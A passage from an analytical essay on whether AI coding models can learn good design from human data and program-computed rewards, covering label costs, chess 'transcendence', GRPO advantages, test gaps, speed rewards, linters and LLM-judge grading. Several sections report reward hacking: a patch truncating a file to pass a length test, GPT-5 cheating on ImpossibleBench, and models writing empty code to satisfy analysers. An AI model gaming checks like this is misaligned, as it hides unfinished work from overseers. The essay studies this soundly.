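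So there are many verdicts, but most carry little information. According to GitHub's annual figures, reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), developers merge about 86 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI involvement within two weeks. A model that always predicted a merge would therefore be right at least 86 per cent of the time without having learned anything about code. In many of these merges, people are presumably approving their own work. The verdicts are also noisy, as METR's study of maintainers showed, and a refusal may mean only that the contributor stopped replying.

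A thread that compares several designs, like the one in Django, is much more valuable. If one pull request in a thousand has such a thread, ten million pull requests would contain ten thousand of them. The real share could easily be ten times higher or lower, but even if these threads are rare, there may still be thousands of them.

Issue threads often contain facts that the code leaves out, such as which database a user runs or which old version a company can't stop using, but many threads end before anyone discusses a design. Design documents give reasons for decisions, and the best ones also explain why their writers rejected other options, but few are public. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, includes the Python Enhancement Proposals, in which developers argue for changes to the Python language. It counts 661 of them and describes them as long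 and highly polished. They are also unrepresentative, since few programmers make decisions that affect every user of a programming language.

Most programming happens in private. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of the site's 630 million repositories are public, but that only about 18.5 per cent of contributions went to public ones. The large code datasets reviewed in *CIDR* (2026), including The Stack, use only public repositories. An AI company could get many more examples of commercial decisions by licensing private code or training on its own engineers' reviews, though some of the context for those decisions, such as a promise to a customer, may be only in someone's email.

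A smaller share of new records also comes from human work. According to @IT, agents started 17 per cent of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent in September. A person who reviews an agent's patch still provides a human judgement of it. But some of the figures on falling review suggest that people merge patches without reading them, and we can learn very little about the code from those merges.

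None of these sources reliably shows what would have happened if the project had chosen differently. Premise 3 is therefore right about examples that combine a decision, its context, the alternatives and the outcome. It is much weaker if a model can learn from millions of incomplete examples that each contain one or two of these four parts.

### What it would cost to make more

Companies can also pay experts to produce labels. FrontierCode gives an idea of the price, because Lu and colleagues report that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. That is at least 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. A member of the team, in a discussion copied by TechStackups, puts the number of rubric criteria at 3,000, which works out at 20 per task and two hours per criterion. The table shows what a hundred times as much would take, with hourly rates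 that are only assumptions:

| | FrontierCode | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 150 | 15,000 |
| Rubric criteria | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Expert hours | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Person-years (2,000 hours each) | 3 | 300 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $0.6 million | $60 million |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| Maintainers, at 300 hours each | 20 | 2,000 |

AI companies seldom publish what they pay experts for training data. But the largest ones spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so they could afford $120 million if they thought the labels would improve their models.

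Finding enough maintainers would be harder. A maintainer's judgement is valuable because she knows the project, and a stranger hired at the same rate would have to learn it first. Two thousand maintainers would be one for every five of the 10,000 most popular repositories. Many would have other jobs, and some would refuse to help train a model that might replace them.

Maintainers could produce more examples with quicker labels, such as comparisons between two patches for their own projects. If each comparison takes half an hour, 600,000 hours would yield 1.2 million comparisons, enough to cover 400,000 pairs if three people judge each pair to reduce noise. A rubric takes far longer to write, but a program and an LLM judge can then use it to grade any number of attempts at the same task.

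Outcomes are the hardest labels to buy, because nobody can know this year whether a design will still suit a product in five years. A company could instead ask maintainers about decisions they made in 2021. They would know what happened next, but hindsight might make the winning choice look more obvious than it was, and they would have to guess how the alternative would have turned out.

For decisions that a maintainer can judge today, labels are scarce mostly because companies have not chosen to pay for more of them. The shortage is harder to fix for decisions whose merit depends on a product's future.

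### Whether a model can surpass its examples

More labels might still not be enough because, according to premise 3, the examples also show expert level at best. A Tech Trenches essay makes the stronger claim that the examples pull a model well below that level. It argues that a model writes mediocre code because it reproduces the most probable pattern, and most projects on GitHub are personal, inactive or abandoned. The essay adds that prompts can't fix this, since an instruction is only one signal against millions of bad examples.

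The claim about prompts looks wrong, at least for recent models. In SlopCodeBench, one added instruction made GPT-5.5's programs less eroded than the average human repository. The theory behind the claim also leaves out the fact that a model predicts the next token *given* what comes before it. Suppose 10 per cent of training code comes from experts, who choose the better of two designs 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 20 per cent of the time. With no other information, the model should give the better design a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27 per cent. If the surrounding code has a style that is 20 times as common among experts as among everyone else, the chance that an expert is writing rises from 10 to 69 per cent, and the probability of the better design rises to about 68 per cent.

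Developers can strengthen this effect by removing bad code from the training data or by labelling good code as good. Either method could make a model nearly as good as its best examples, but neither trains it to surpass them.

A model can outperform the people it learned from by averaging their decisions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the moves and results of human chess games from the website Lichess. Separate models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. To estimate each model's rating, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

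They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its predictions. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near temperature 0, it always plays the move it gives the highest probability. Suppose every player finds the right move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes various mistakes. At temperature 1 the model also finds the right move 60 per cent of the time, but near 0 it finds it every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when every expert is equally likely to supply each example, an exact imitator at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert in its data, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores.

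The improvement came from a few positions where a weak player might make a mistake that loses the game. A near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players differ less from one another, and they did find less variety in the moves of the 1500 group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create a superhuman programmer by averaging expert ones. The researchers also say that their result is about removing errors and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

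Averaging can greatly reduce errors when they are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

Some programming errors vary from one programmer to the next. One forgets to close a file, another mixes up two variables, and a model that has seen thousands of similar functions can avoid both slips. But programmers also share habits. If most of them use `distinct()` to remove duplicate rows, a low temperature makes the model choose it every time, even when it is wrong. The right contextual decision also often differs between projects. If eight in ten payment providers ignore repeated order numbers, most projects will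 retry a payment, but retrying is wrong for a company whose provider charges twice.

Abreu and colleagues describe another way to surpass every individual in the data, which is to rely on different experts for different subjects. This requires people to write more about what they know well. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition is that

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

has a positive average over the test tasks, where r is how well each expert does on a task and g is the probability that an example of that task comes from that expert. Take password storage, and suppose a security specialist scores 0.9 and an ordinary programmer 0.5, but ordinary programmers write 95 per cent of the examples. The product is 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.36, so this task counts against the model. The inner workings of an encryption library would probably count in its favour, since few people other than specialists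 write them.

A model might also combine knowledge that no single person has. For example, one programmer may know how a function behaves on PostgreSQL and another how Django builds its queries, when the right fix depends on both facts. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation", and of their three routes it seems the most relevant to design. The model has to reason from the facts, because nobody has written down a solution it could copy.

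Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor can be better than the people it predicts. He gives the example of a web page that lists scrambled strings beside the original texts. Anyone can make such a list by running a scrambling function, but a model would have to break the function to predict the original text from the scrambled string. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), which presents MIRI's view, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws that govern its motion. A model that learned to predict his next entry accurately enough would have to learn something about planetary motion that Brahe didn't know.

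Software histories contain entries like Brahe's, because programmers record failures they did not foresee. Suppose a model reads Django's history up to the day the project merged `distinct()` and has to predict what comes next. It will do better at predicting the later removal of `distinct()` if it notices the problem with PostgreSQL that the reviewers missed. Training on whole histories rewards noticing such problems, but training on single files doesn't, because the removal isn't there to predict.

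The reward may be far too weak to matter. One removed call is a few tokens among billions, and a model can lower its average error more easily by learning something common. A reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* acknowledges that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to how well a particular system will do. *If Anyone Builds It* claims only that a model trained to imitate can surpass its teachers in principle, and notes that language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's laws. Its other example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players after training on human games, but AlphaGo also played against itself, so it did more than imitate.

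A model may also fail to use what it has learned when it writes code. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can foresee a person's mistakes and therefore acts them out. Similarly, a model that predicts the trouble with `distinct()` may still write `distinct()` when someone asks for a patch, because a programmer probably would have. Developers have to make the model use what it knows, for instance by asking it to review its own work or by rewarding better answers. So under the prediction argument, human skill doesn't limit what a model could learn from human data, but how the model would learn to act on that knowledge remains an open question.

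### Inferring the decision without a label

Premise 2 would be false for many decisions if a model could work out the right choice from the repository and general knowledge, as engineers new to a project often do. FrontierCode's tasks require roughly this skill, and Opus 5.5 earns more than half of the available points on version 1.1.

But an agent can also score well from memory, because the projects are public and a model may have read their later versions in training. The benchmark's penalty for looking up solutions online doesn't prevent this. Even a model that doesn't know the project may choose correctly if the right answer is the usual one.

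There is some evidence that models rely on memory. A 2025 study led by Alex Gu at MIT, reported by Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, found that models did best on tasks resembling their training examples and were less effective with rare languages, specialised libraries and companies' internal tools. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because internal tools often have poor documentation, which would make it harder for anyone to infer how they work. The models studied were also much less capable than today's.

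A model tested on private code cannot rely on having memorized that code. Epoch AI holds back three of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate existing software, and expects the abilities the benchmark measures to carry over to unseen code. Only a small share of runs lost credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose codebases are also new to the agents, which suggests that models can learn a fair amount about an unfamiliar project. But an unseen project may follow ordinary conventions, and a model that writes ordinary code will then often be right without having inferred anything about the project.

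A better test would change only the fact that decides the answer. Researchers could take the payment code and write documentation for two invented providers, one that ignores requests with a repeated order number and one that charges the customer again. A model that reasons from the documentation should retry the payment with the first provider and check the payment's status with the second. A model that relies on common practice would do the same thing with both.

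A model should get credit for a pair only if it gets both cases right. With 100 pairs, a model that always retries gets 100 of the 200 cases right, which looks like partial success, but it gets no pairs right. A model that guesses at random gets about 25 pairs right. Researchers would also need pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the provider's name, to check that the model doesn't change its answer whenever the documentation changes.

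A model that passed would still have learned from training that a lost reply doesn't mean a failed payment, but an expert relies on the same general knowledge. Passing would show that the model can apply this knowledge to a project for which it has no labelled example, which it couldn't do well if premise 2 were true.

The method works only when a single fact determines the right decision. If a team is deciding whether to spend a month adding support for a second currency, researchers have no page of documentation to swap. They could instead take private projects from several years ago, give the model and some experienced engineers the files from that time, and ask each to predict which work would prove worth the effort. If the model did as well as the engineers without any training on such outcomes, that would cast doubt on premise 2 even for the decisions where it looks strongest.

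## Feedback that a program can compute

Premise 4 of the sceptic's argument is that feedback signals that take little computation measure something other than good design. The main candidates are tests, timers, static analysers and proof checkers. Researchers call a score from any of these a verifiable reward, because a program computes it and anyone can recompute it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever suitable tests exist.

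### What a model learns from a passing test

The simple form of reinforcement learning weights each attempt by its score minus the average. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also divides by the standard deviation, which gives the attempt's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and five pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each pass gets 0.375 / 0.484 = +0.77, and each failure gets −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. If two of the passing solutions are clean and three are messy, all five still get +0.77.

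If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one solution is elegant and the other seven are messy. All eight attempts pass more often as models improve, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts fail, which is a problem for weak models.

Rewarding passes can still favour clean code if clean code passes more often. Suppose a model writes clean and messy solutions equally often, and 80 per cent of the clean ones pass but only 50 per cent of the messy ones. Over many attempts, the clean solutions have an average advantage of about +0.31 and the messy ones −0.31. Training then makes the model write clean code more often, although the reward doesn't measure cleanliness. But this works only when the mess causes failures during the task. If the task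 ends as soon as the code works, a design that will make next year's changes harder doesn't reduce the reward.

### Tests that check only part of the task

Tests don't fully measure functional correctness either. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 agent attempts that had passed all the tests for their tasks in five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. For each attempt, one agent listed what the task description required and wrote new tests for anything the patch may have missed. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent then rejected tests for anything the description didn't require.

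The new tests failed 1,545 (34.4 per cent) of the attempts previously counted as successes. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

Some of the faults were ordinary oversights. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. One patch copies the values one at a time, which fails when a programmer assigns a list to its own reverse. The list [1, 2, 3] should become [3, 2, 1], but the patch overwrites the 3 before copying it and produces [1, 2, 1]. The official tests didn't cover this case.

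Another patch looks like reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. One test required a compressed file to be smaller than a second file. When it wasn't, the patch cut off the end, so it was no longer a valid compressed file. The patch passed because the test compared only the lengths. In training, an attempt like this would get the same advantage as a legitimate one, and the trick would become more common.

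Models sometimes go further than this if the tests allow it. ImpossibleBench is a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on improving AI-written code, reports that GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one part of the benchmark.

Yao and colleagues' results show that developers can repair incomplete tests automatically to some extent. A cheaper version of the method audits a random sample of attempts and reuses each new test on all the other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4 per cent of the faulty attempts for 15.4 per cent of the cost. But every new test had to accept the human reference solution, so the method couldn't catch anything that the human had missed. It can only make the reward a better check that a patch does what the reference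 does. For the same reason, the results don't show that experts would have done better.

### Existing programs and proofs as specifications

When a model has to reproduce a finished program, developers can generate as many tests as they like. They run the program on a new input, record the output and require the model's version to produce the same output. The existing program serves as the specification, so nobody has to label the correct outputs by hand.

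In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate existing software without seeing its source code, and hidden tests check that their program reproduces the original's output exactly. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent. Opus recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

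No model recreated any of the largest programs, though even failed attempts typically passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. The targets are open-source programs, so the models may have seen the original code in training. The researchers don't think memorisation explains most of the results, but they can't rule out that it helped.

This signal covers much larger tasks than the tests in a typical pull request, so it may indirectly reward good design somewhat, because an agent that writes messy code in the first thousand lines has to work with it for the next fifteen thousand. But the agent can learn everything the program must do by running the original, and those requirements won't change, so it doesn't need to leave room for new features. A copy that puts everything in one enormous function gets a full score if its output matches. The goal is also only to match the original program, including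 any bugs that affect its output.

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests check only the inputs that are tried. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes a formal specification, the code and a proof that the code satisfies the specification. A proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. If the checker is sound, it won't accept a false proof, so a reward based on it is much harder to hack than one based on a test suite.

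A model can still exploit the specification. If the specification only requires a sorting function to return its items in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require every item to appear in the output as often as it does in the input. These two conditions describe sorting completely, but a slow, unreadable function can still satisfy both.

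Writing a formal specification still involves contextual decisions, because someone has to find out the relevant facts and write them down. For example, a checker could verify that a piece of payment code never charges a customer twice, but only under an assumption about what the payment provider does with a repeated order number. If the specification wrongly assumes that the provider ignores repeats, the proof will succeed and the customer may still pay twice.

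### Where timing has carried systems past experts

A program can measure speed directly, so premise 4 doesn't hold for this aspect of code quality. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort very short lists and was rewarded for correct results and speed. It worked in assembly language, which consists of the processor's own basic instructions. It found routines faster than the ones experts had tuned, and the LLVM project added them to its C++ standard library.

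AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models and can work on many kinds of program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some programs from its collection and asks language models to modify them.
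3. It compiles the new versions, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct versions join the collection, and the process repeats. The system also keeps programs that differ in things like length, so that the search doesn't settle too early on variations of one idea.

AlphaEvolve doesn't train its language models during this process. It uses the score only to choose which programs to keep, so it can use an evaluator that would be too slow or too specialised for training.

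*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists some of AlphaEvolve's uses, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels for matrix multiplication (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes new mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found using a mathematical score instead of running time. Others have built open versions. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

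People still contributed a lot of judgement to these results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with many state-of-the-art results, but it also says that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. So they made the contextual decisions when they wrote the evaluator. The winning programs may also be hard to maintain. Kadam found no study that scored evolved code for readability or maintainability.

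Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, speeding up a program that trains a small language model. It reports a speed-up of about 52 times by April 2026, and estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The result is impressive, but a fourfold speed-up isn't the best an expert could do in a week. Anthropic also chose the task and measured the results itself.

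Agents have done much worse when they had to speed up part of a large project. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine widely used libraries, mostly in Python. Each task has a workload to speed up, tests that the code must still pass and an expert's patch for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct patches 81 per cent of the time but captured only 4.1 per cent of the experts' speed-up, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, also compares agents with experts.

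*SWE-fficiency* favours the experts because it includes only tasks where an expert achieved a significant speed-up, and leaves out those where experts tried and failed. Sonnet 4.5 is also a year old. Still, 4.1 per cent is so low that the selection of tasks probably explains only part of the gap.

A timer was available in these tasks too, so the lack of a signal can't explain why AlphaEvolve did so much better. AlphaEvolve's users choose code worth improving, build an evaluator for it and let the system try many versions. An agent working in a large library has to find the slow code itself, and it may stop after the first change that helps.

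### Why speed is hard to put in the reward

Searching through many versions of every function would take a lot of computation, so it would help if models wrote fast code the first time. Chambon and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to teach models to do this on programming-contest problems by adding a reward for shorter running time, and found that it hardly worked. On one of their stricter measures, a program succeeds only if it is correct and ranks among the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions. Adding the reward raised the success rate on this measure by 0.6 percentage points.

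Timing noise is part of the problem. The original contest tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a random delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on machines that were also running the training, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentile points.

GRPO can magnify this noise. Suppose all eight attempts pass and are equally fast, but random delays give four of them a reward of 1.00 and the other four 1.01. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The +1 pushes the model towards the lucky attempts more strongly than the +0.77 in the earlier example pushed it towards a passing solution.

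How the reward combines speed with correctness also matters. If a correct program earns 1 point and a fast one earns 0.5, whether or not it is correct, a model can benefit from failing quickly. For example, if all eight attempts are wrong but four stop at once and collect the 0.5 points for speed, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A gated reward avoids this by counting speed only when the program is correct. All eight attempts then get zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

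Afterburner, an earlier system, added up scores for format, correctness and speed. Chambon and colleagues say that it made code more efficient overall, but that the share of solutions slower than every human solution rose from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent.

They compared additive rewards with gated ones and several other combinations, and tried three places to bring in time:

| When time counts | How | Main drawback |
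|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs | Choose which speed tests to use | Less precise pressure when workloads vary |
| While it runs | Set a time limit for each test | A badly chosen limit can remove the whole signal |
| After it has run | Rank it against human solutions | Often needs the running times of many human solutions |

They also generated larger tests that take long enough to distinguish fast programs from slow ones, and ran these tests on separate machines. Before training, they used a simulation based on human solutions to discard unpromising rewards.

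With the best combinations of these methods, a Meta model with 32 billion parameters wrote code that was both correct and among the fastest 30 per cent in 30.9 per cent of its attempts, up from 13.7 per cent with ordinary training on tests. It didn't become less correct. The approach suits contest problems particularly well because thousands of people have already solved them, so there are many running times to compare with. Most functions in a company's code have been written only once and have no such times for comparison.

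The model still trailed the best human solutions. Large gains in speed often come from a better complexity class, meaning that running time grows more slowly as the input gets larger. For example, a program might compare each item with one other item instead of all of them. The model made such an improvement in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the fastest correct human solutions.

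Training has gone further on GPU kernels, where the code is short and speed is nearly all that matters. Kadam cites a system called CUDA Agent, whose kernels were faster than the standard automatic compiler's on 100, 100 and 92 per cent of tasks at three levels of difficulty. These results don't show whether its kernels would beat those of an expert who had a week to tune each one.

### What analysers reward

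A model trained only to score well on a static analyser, the obvious verifiable reward for maintainability, can do so by writing almost nothing. Kadam describes a training project, REAL, in which rewarding quality alone produced empty code or comments. In another project, PurpCode, models learned that generating no code always avoids security faults. Nearly empty output has also scored 100 per cent on the Maintainability Index.

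Training a model only on an analyser's feedback doesn't always end this way. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, which refines a whole program in several passes instead of writing it token by token. It solved 67.1 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, when the only reward was the score from Pylint, a linter, compared with 53.9 per cent when the only reward came from tests.

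This doesn't mean Pylint measures correctness better than tests. DiffuCoder failed nearly all the difficult training tasks, so most groups of attempts had no passes, and the tests gave it nothing to learn from in those groups. Pylint can give different scores to two programs that both fail. But rewarding the model just for producing code that a program could extract from its answer raised its HumanEval result to 65.2 per cent, so most of the improvement on that benchmark had little to do with code quality. Pylint's lead over tests was less than one percentage point on two other benchmarks, and for a second model the benefits varied by benchmark.

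The usual remedy for empty code is to require passing tests as well. Kadam trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with a reward for programs that passed their tests and had no analyser warnings. Neither version collapsed into writing empty code. When each model wrote four programs and a ranking program kept the best, the trained versions had about a third fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the untrained ones. But human raters scored the trained versions' code only 0.07 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, well within the margin of error of about 0.26.

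Showing a model the analyser's warnings and asking it to fix them had a similar result. In Kadam's experiments, this removed more than 60 per cent of the maintainability warnings from the code of all four models. Yet for all four, an LLM judge rated the revised code lower than code chosen from several independent attempts. In another study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that had satisfied a security analyser.

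So premise 4 looks right about analysers, even when tests prevent the crudest gaming. A model can learn to avoid what the analyser reports without writing code that people find noticeably better.

### Techniques at equal budgets

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to improve AI-written code, many of which use feedback from a program. Kadam's review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. A technique that makes code more secure may also make it harder to read, and most of the studies would not have detected this.

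Many techniques also call the model several times, but the studies often compare the result with a single attempt, and a model given several attempts may do better without any special technique. The simplest way to use several attempts is best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. Kadam compared 66 of the techniques with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Kadam's version of best-of-n discards programs that fail the examples in the task, then ranks the rest by their analyser warnings.

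| Result on the technique's main target | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Clearly better than best-of-n | 1 |
| No clear difference | 43 |
| Clearly worse than best-of-n | 22 |

With 66 comparisons, one or two clear wins would be likely by chance. Yet 51 of the techniques improved on a single attempt. Much of the gain in the original studies therefore probably came from extra attempts.

The maintainability test favoured best-of-n, because Kadam's main measure for the 15 techniques in that group was Pylint's score, and Pylint is also one of the analysers that best-of-n uses to choose its winner. The other 51 techniques, which aimed at efficiency or security, didn't have this problem. The best-of-n run made about four calls per task, while the techniques varied widely in how much compute they used. But when Kadam compared each family of techniques with a best-of-n run that used similar compute, the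 number of techniques that beat it on every target, ignoring margins of error, rose only from 16 to 19.

The review is a preprint by a single author, who works at a software company. An AI model helped to screen the studies and extract their results, and a second person who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of the entries. The human raters were the author and colleagues from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a tested model and a judge, though a second judge, from OpenAI, ranked the models in a similar order. I trust the general finding about extra attempts more than the exact counts, because it agrees with earlier work on code repair.

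Kadam also compared thirteen current models, each with one attempt per task. The models that solved more new contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings (a correlation of −0.96) and did better on security tests (0.95 and 0.97), but their code was hardly more efficient (0.22 and 0.15). Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70 per cent of the contest problems and gpt-oss-120b, a small older model, solved 22 per cent. On a benchmark that measures efficiency by counting processor instructions, Opus scored 78.1 and gpt-oss 79.4.

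The rise in maintainability is a problem for premise 4. If the signals a program can compute measure other things, it is unclear why the models that were better at passing tests also wrote tidier code. Tidy code may fail less often during training, as in the example with advantages of +0.31 and −0.31. Developers may also have trained the better models on people's judgements of code, but they seldom publish such details. Or the models may have improved only on what analysers count, although the LLM judge's scores rose with capability too. Comparing thirteen finished models can't show which of these explanations is right.

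The finding about efficiency is limited to short programs that the models weren't specifically told to optimise. On GSO and *SWE-fficiency*, where the task is to make code faster, models' scores correlated strongly with their success on DeepSWE (0.95 and 0.98). Three of the thirteen models scored close to zero on everything, which inflates these correlations, and a correlation doesn't measure how close any model came to the experts. But the results suggest that better models can write faster code when speed is the task, even if they don't by default. This would make sense if their training rewarded every correct program equally as long as it finished within the time limit.

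Security was still a serious weakness. On SusVibes, a benchmark of agent tasks with both functional and security tests, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Training should be able to close much of this gap, because a program can run an attack and check whether it succeeds. SecureVibe, a training method that uses feedback from running the code, raised one model's security score on SusVibes by 11.5 points and slightly improved its results on SWE-bench Verified. The method depends on having a test for the attack, so it helps less with weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for.

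## Feedback that rests on judgement

Tests, timers and analysers don't measure whether a maintainer would prefer `Exists()` to `distinct()`. The maintainer can judge that, but she can't review the millions of attempts a model makes in training. Developers can instead have another model predict her verdict. This takes little computation and is meant to reward good design directly, including contextual decisions, so it is the most serious challenge to premise 4. It works only if the predictions are accurate enough and stay accurate when developers train a coding model to score well on them.

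### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is a model that learns from judgements to predict how good an output is. The judgements are usually comparisons, because it is easier to say which of two patches is better than to rate one patch out of ten. Most reward models turn scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two patches, then

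P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If patch A scores 2 and patch B scores 1, the model predicts that a reviewer will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training then raises the score of the patch she chose and lowers the other. The adjustment is larger when her choice was more surprising, in proportion to 0.27 if she chose A and 0.73 if she chose B. Over many comparisons, the scores come to reflect what the preferred patches have in common, even if no reviewer could state it as a rule.

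In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models for code on more than 350,000 pairs. Each pair contains a better and a worse piece of code according to one of five criteria, one of which combines readability and maintainability. Many pairs come from GitHub commits, with the code after the change treated as better than the code before it. The researchers kept only single-file changes that a project had merged and not reverted, and had several language models check that each change had one clear purpose.

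On test pairs from other repositories, the largest Themis model picked the more readable or maintainable version 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best earlier reward model. AceCodeRM-32B, an earlier reward model for code, was right on 73.7 per cent of the correctness pairs but only 46.4 per cent of the readability and maintainability pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

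So commit histories contain usable judgements of maintainability, which weakens premise 3 as well as premise 4. But this test is easier than choosing between two competent patches, because about nine in ten of its maintainability pairs come from commits that language models had already identified as improvements in style. Themis is also given only the criterion, the task description and the code. Its score can't reflect the fact that the project already has a date parser, and it would score the payment code the same at both companies unless the task description included how each provider treats repeated order numbers.

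A reward model can rank existing code well and still be a poor target for training. *CodeScaler* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to train coding models with reward models struggled to match training on tests, and were often unstable or led to reward hacking. It reports that training with its own reward model gave better results than training on tests. However, that model is not a specialist in judging design, and its 8-billion-parameter version got 73.5 per cent of the maintainability pairs right in Paul and colleagues' comparison.

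### Judges and rubrics as rewards

An LLM judge needs no special training on comparisons. Developers give it a patch and a rubric and use its grade as the reward. If the judge is an agent, it can also open other files and run the code, so it can consider context that a model like Themis never receives.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used a judge of this kind to train the MiMo-V2.6 models of Xiaomi, the company where most of them work. Their method has three steps:

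1. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and tests decide which ones pass. Training uses only tasks with both passes and failures.
2. An agent examines all the attempts together and can run its own checks. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: a suitable approach (30 per cent of the total), precision (25), minimal changes (20), no side effects (15) and consistency with the codebase (10).
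3. The scores and the agent's comparisons give each passing patch a weight between 0 and 1. Training shifts credit from patches with low weights to patches with high ones, but keeps the total credit for passing the same.

In the earlier Django example, three of eight attempts passed, one with `Exists()` and two with `distinct()`, and each got +0.625. Suppose the grader gives the `Exists()` patch a weight of 1, one `distinct()` patch 0.85, and the other 0.4 because it also rewrites unrelated code. The average weight is 0.75, so multiplying 0.625 by each patch's weight and dividing by 0.75 gives +0.83, +0.71 and +0.33. The total is still 1.875, but the fix that Django's reviewers wanted now gets the most credit.

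The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on tests, using the smaller of their two models. After 28 training steps, the model trained with the grader solved 62.2 per cent of DeepSWE's tasks and the other solved 50.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 then rated the quality of attempts at 30 of the tasks without knowing which model had made them. The grader-trained model averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the other 3.70. Among patches that passed the tests, the grader-trained model's won 69.8 per cent of the comparisons on average.

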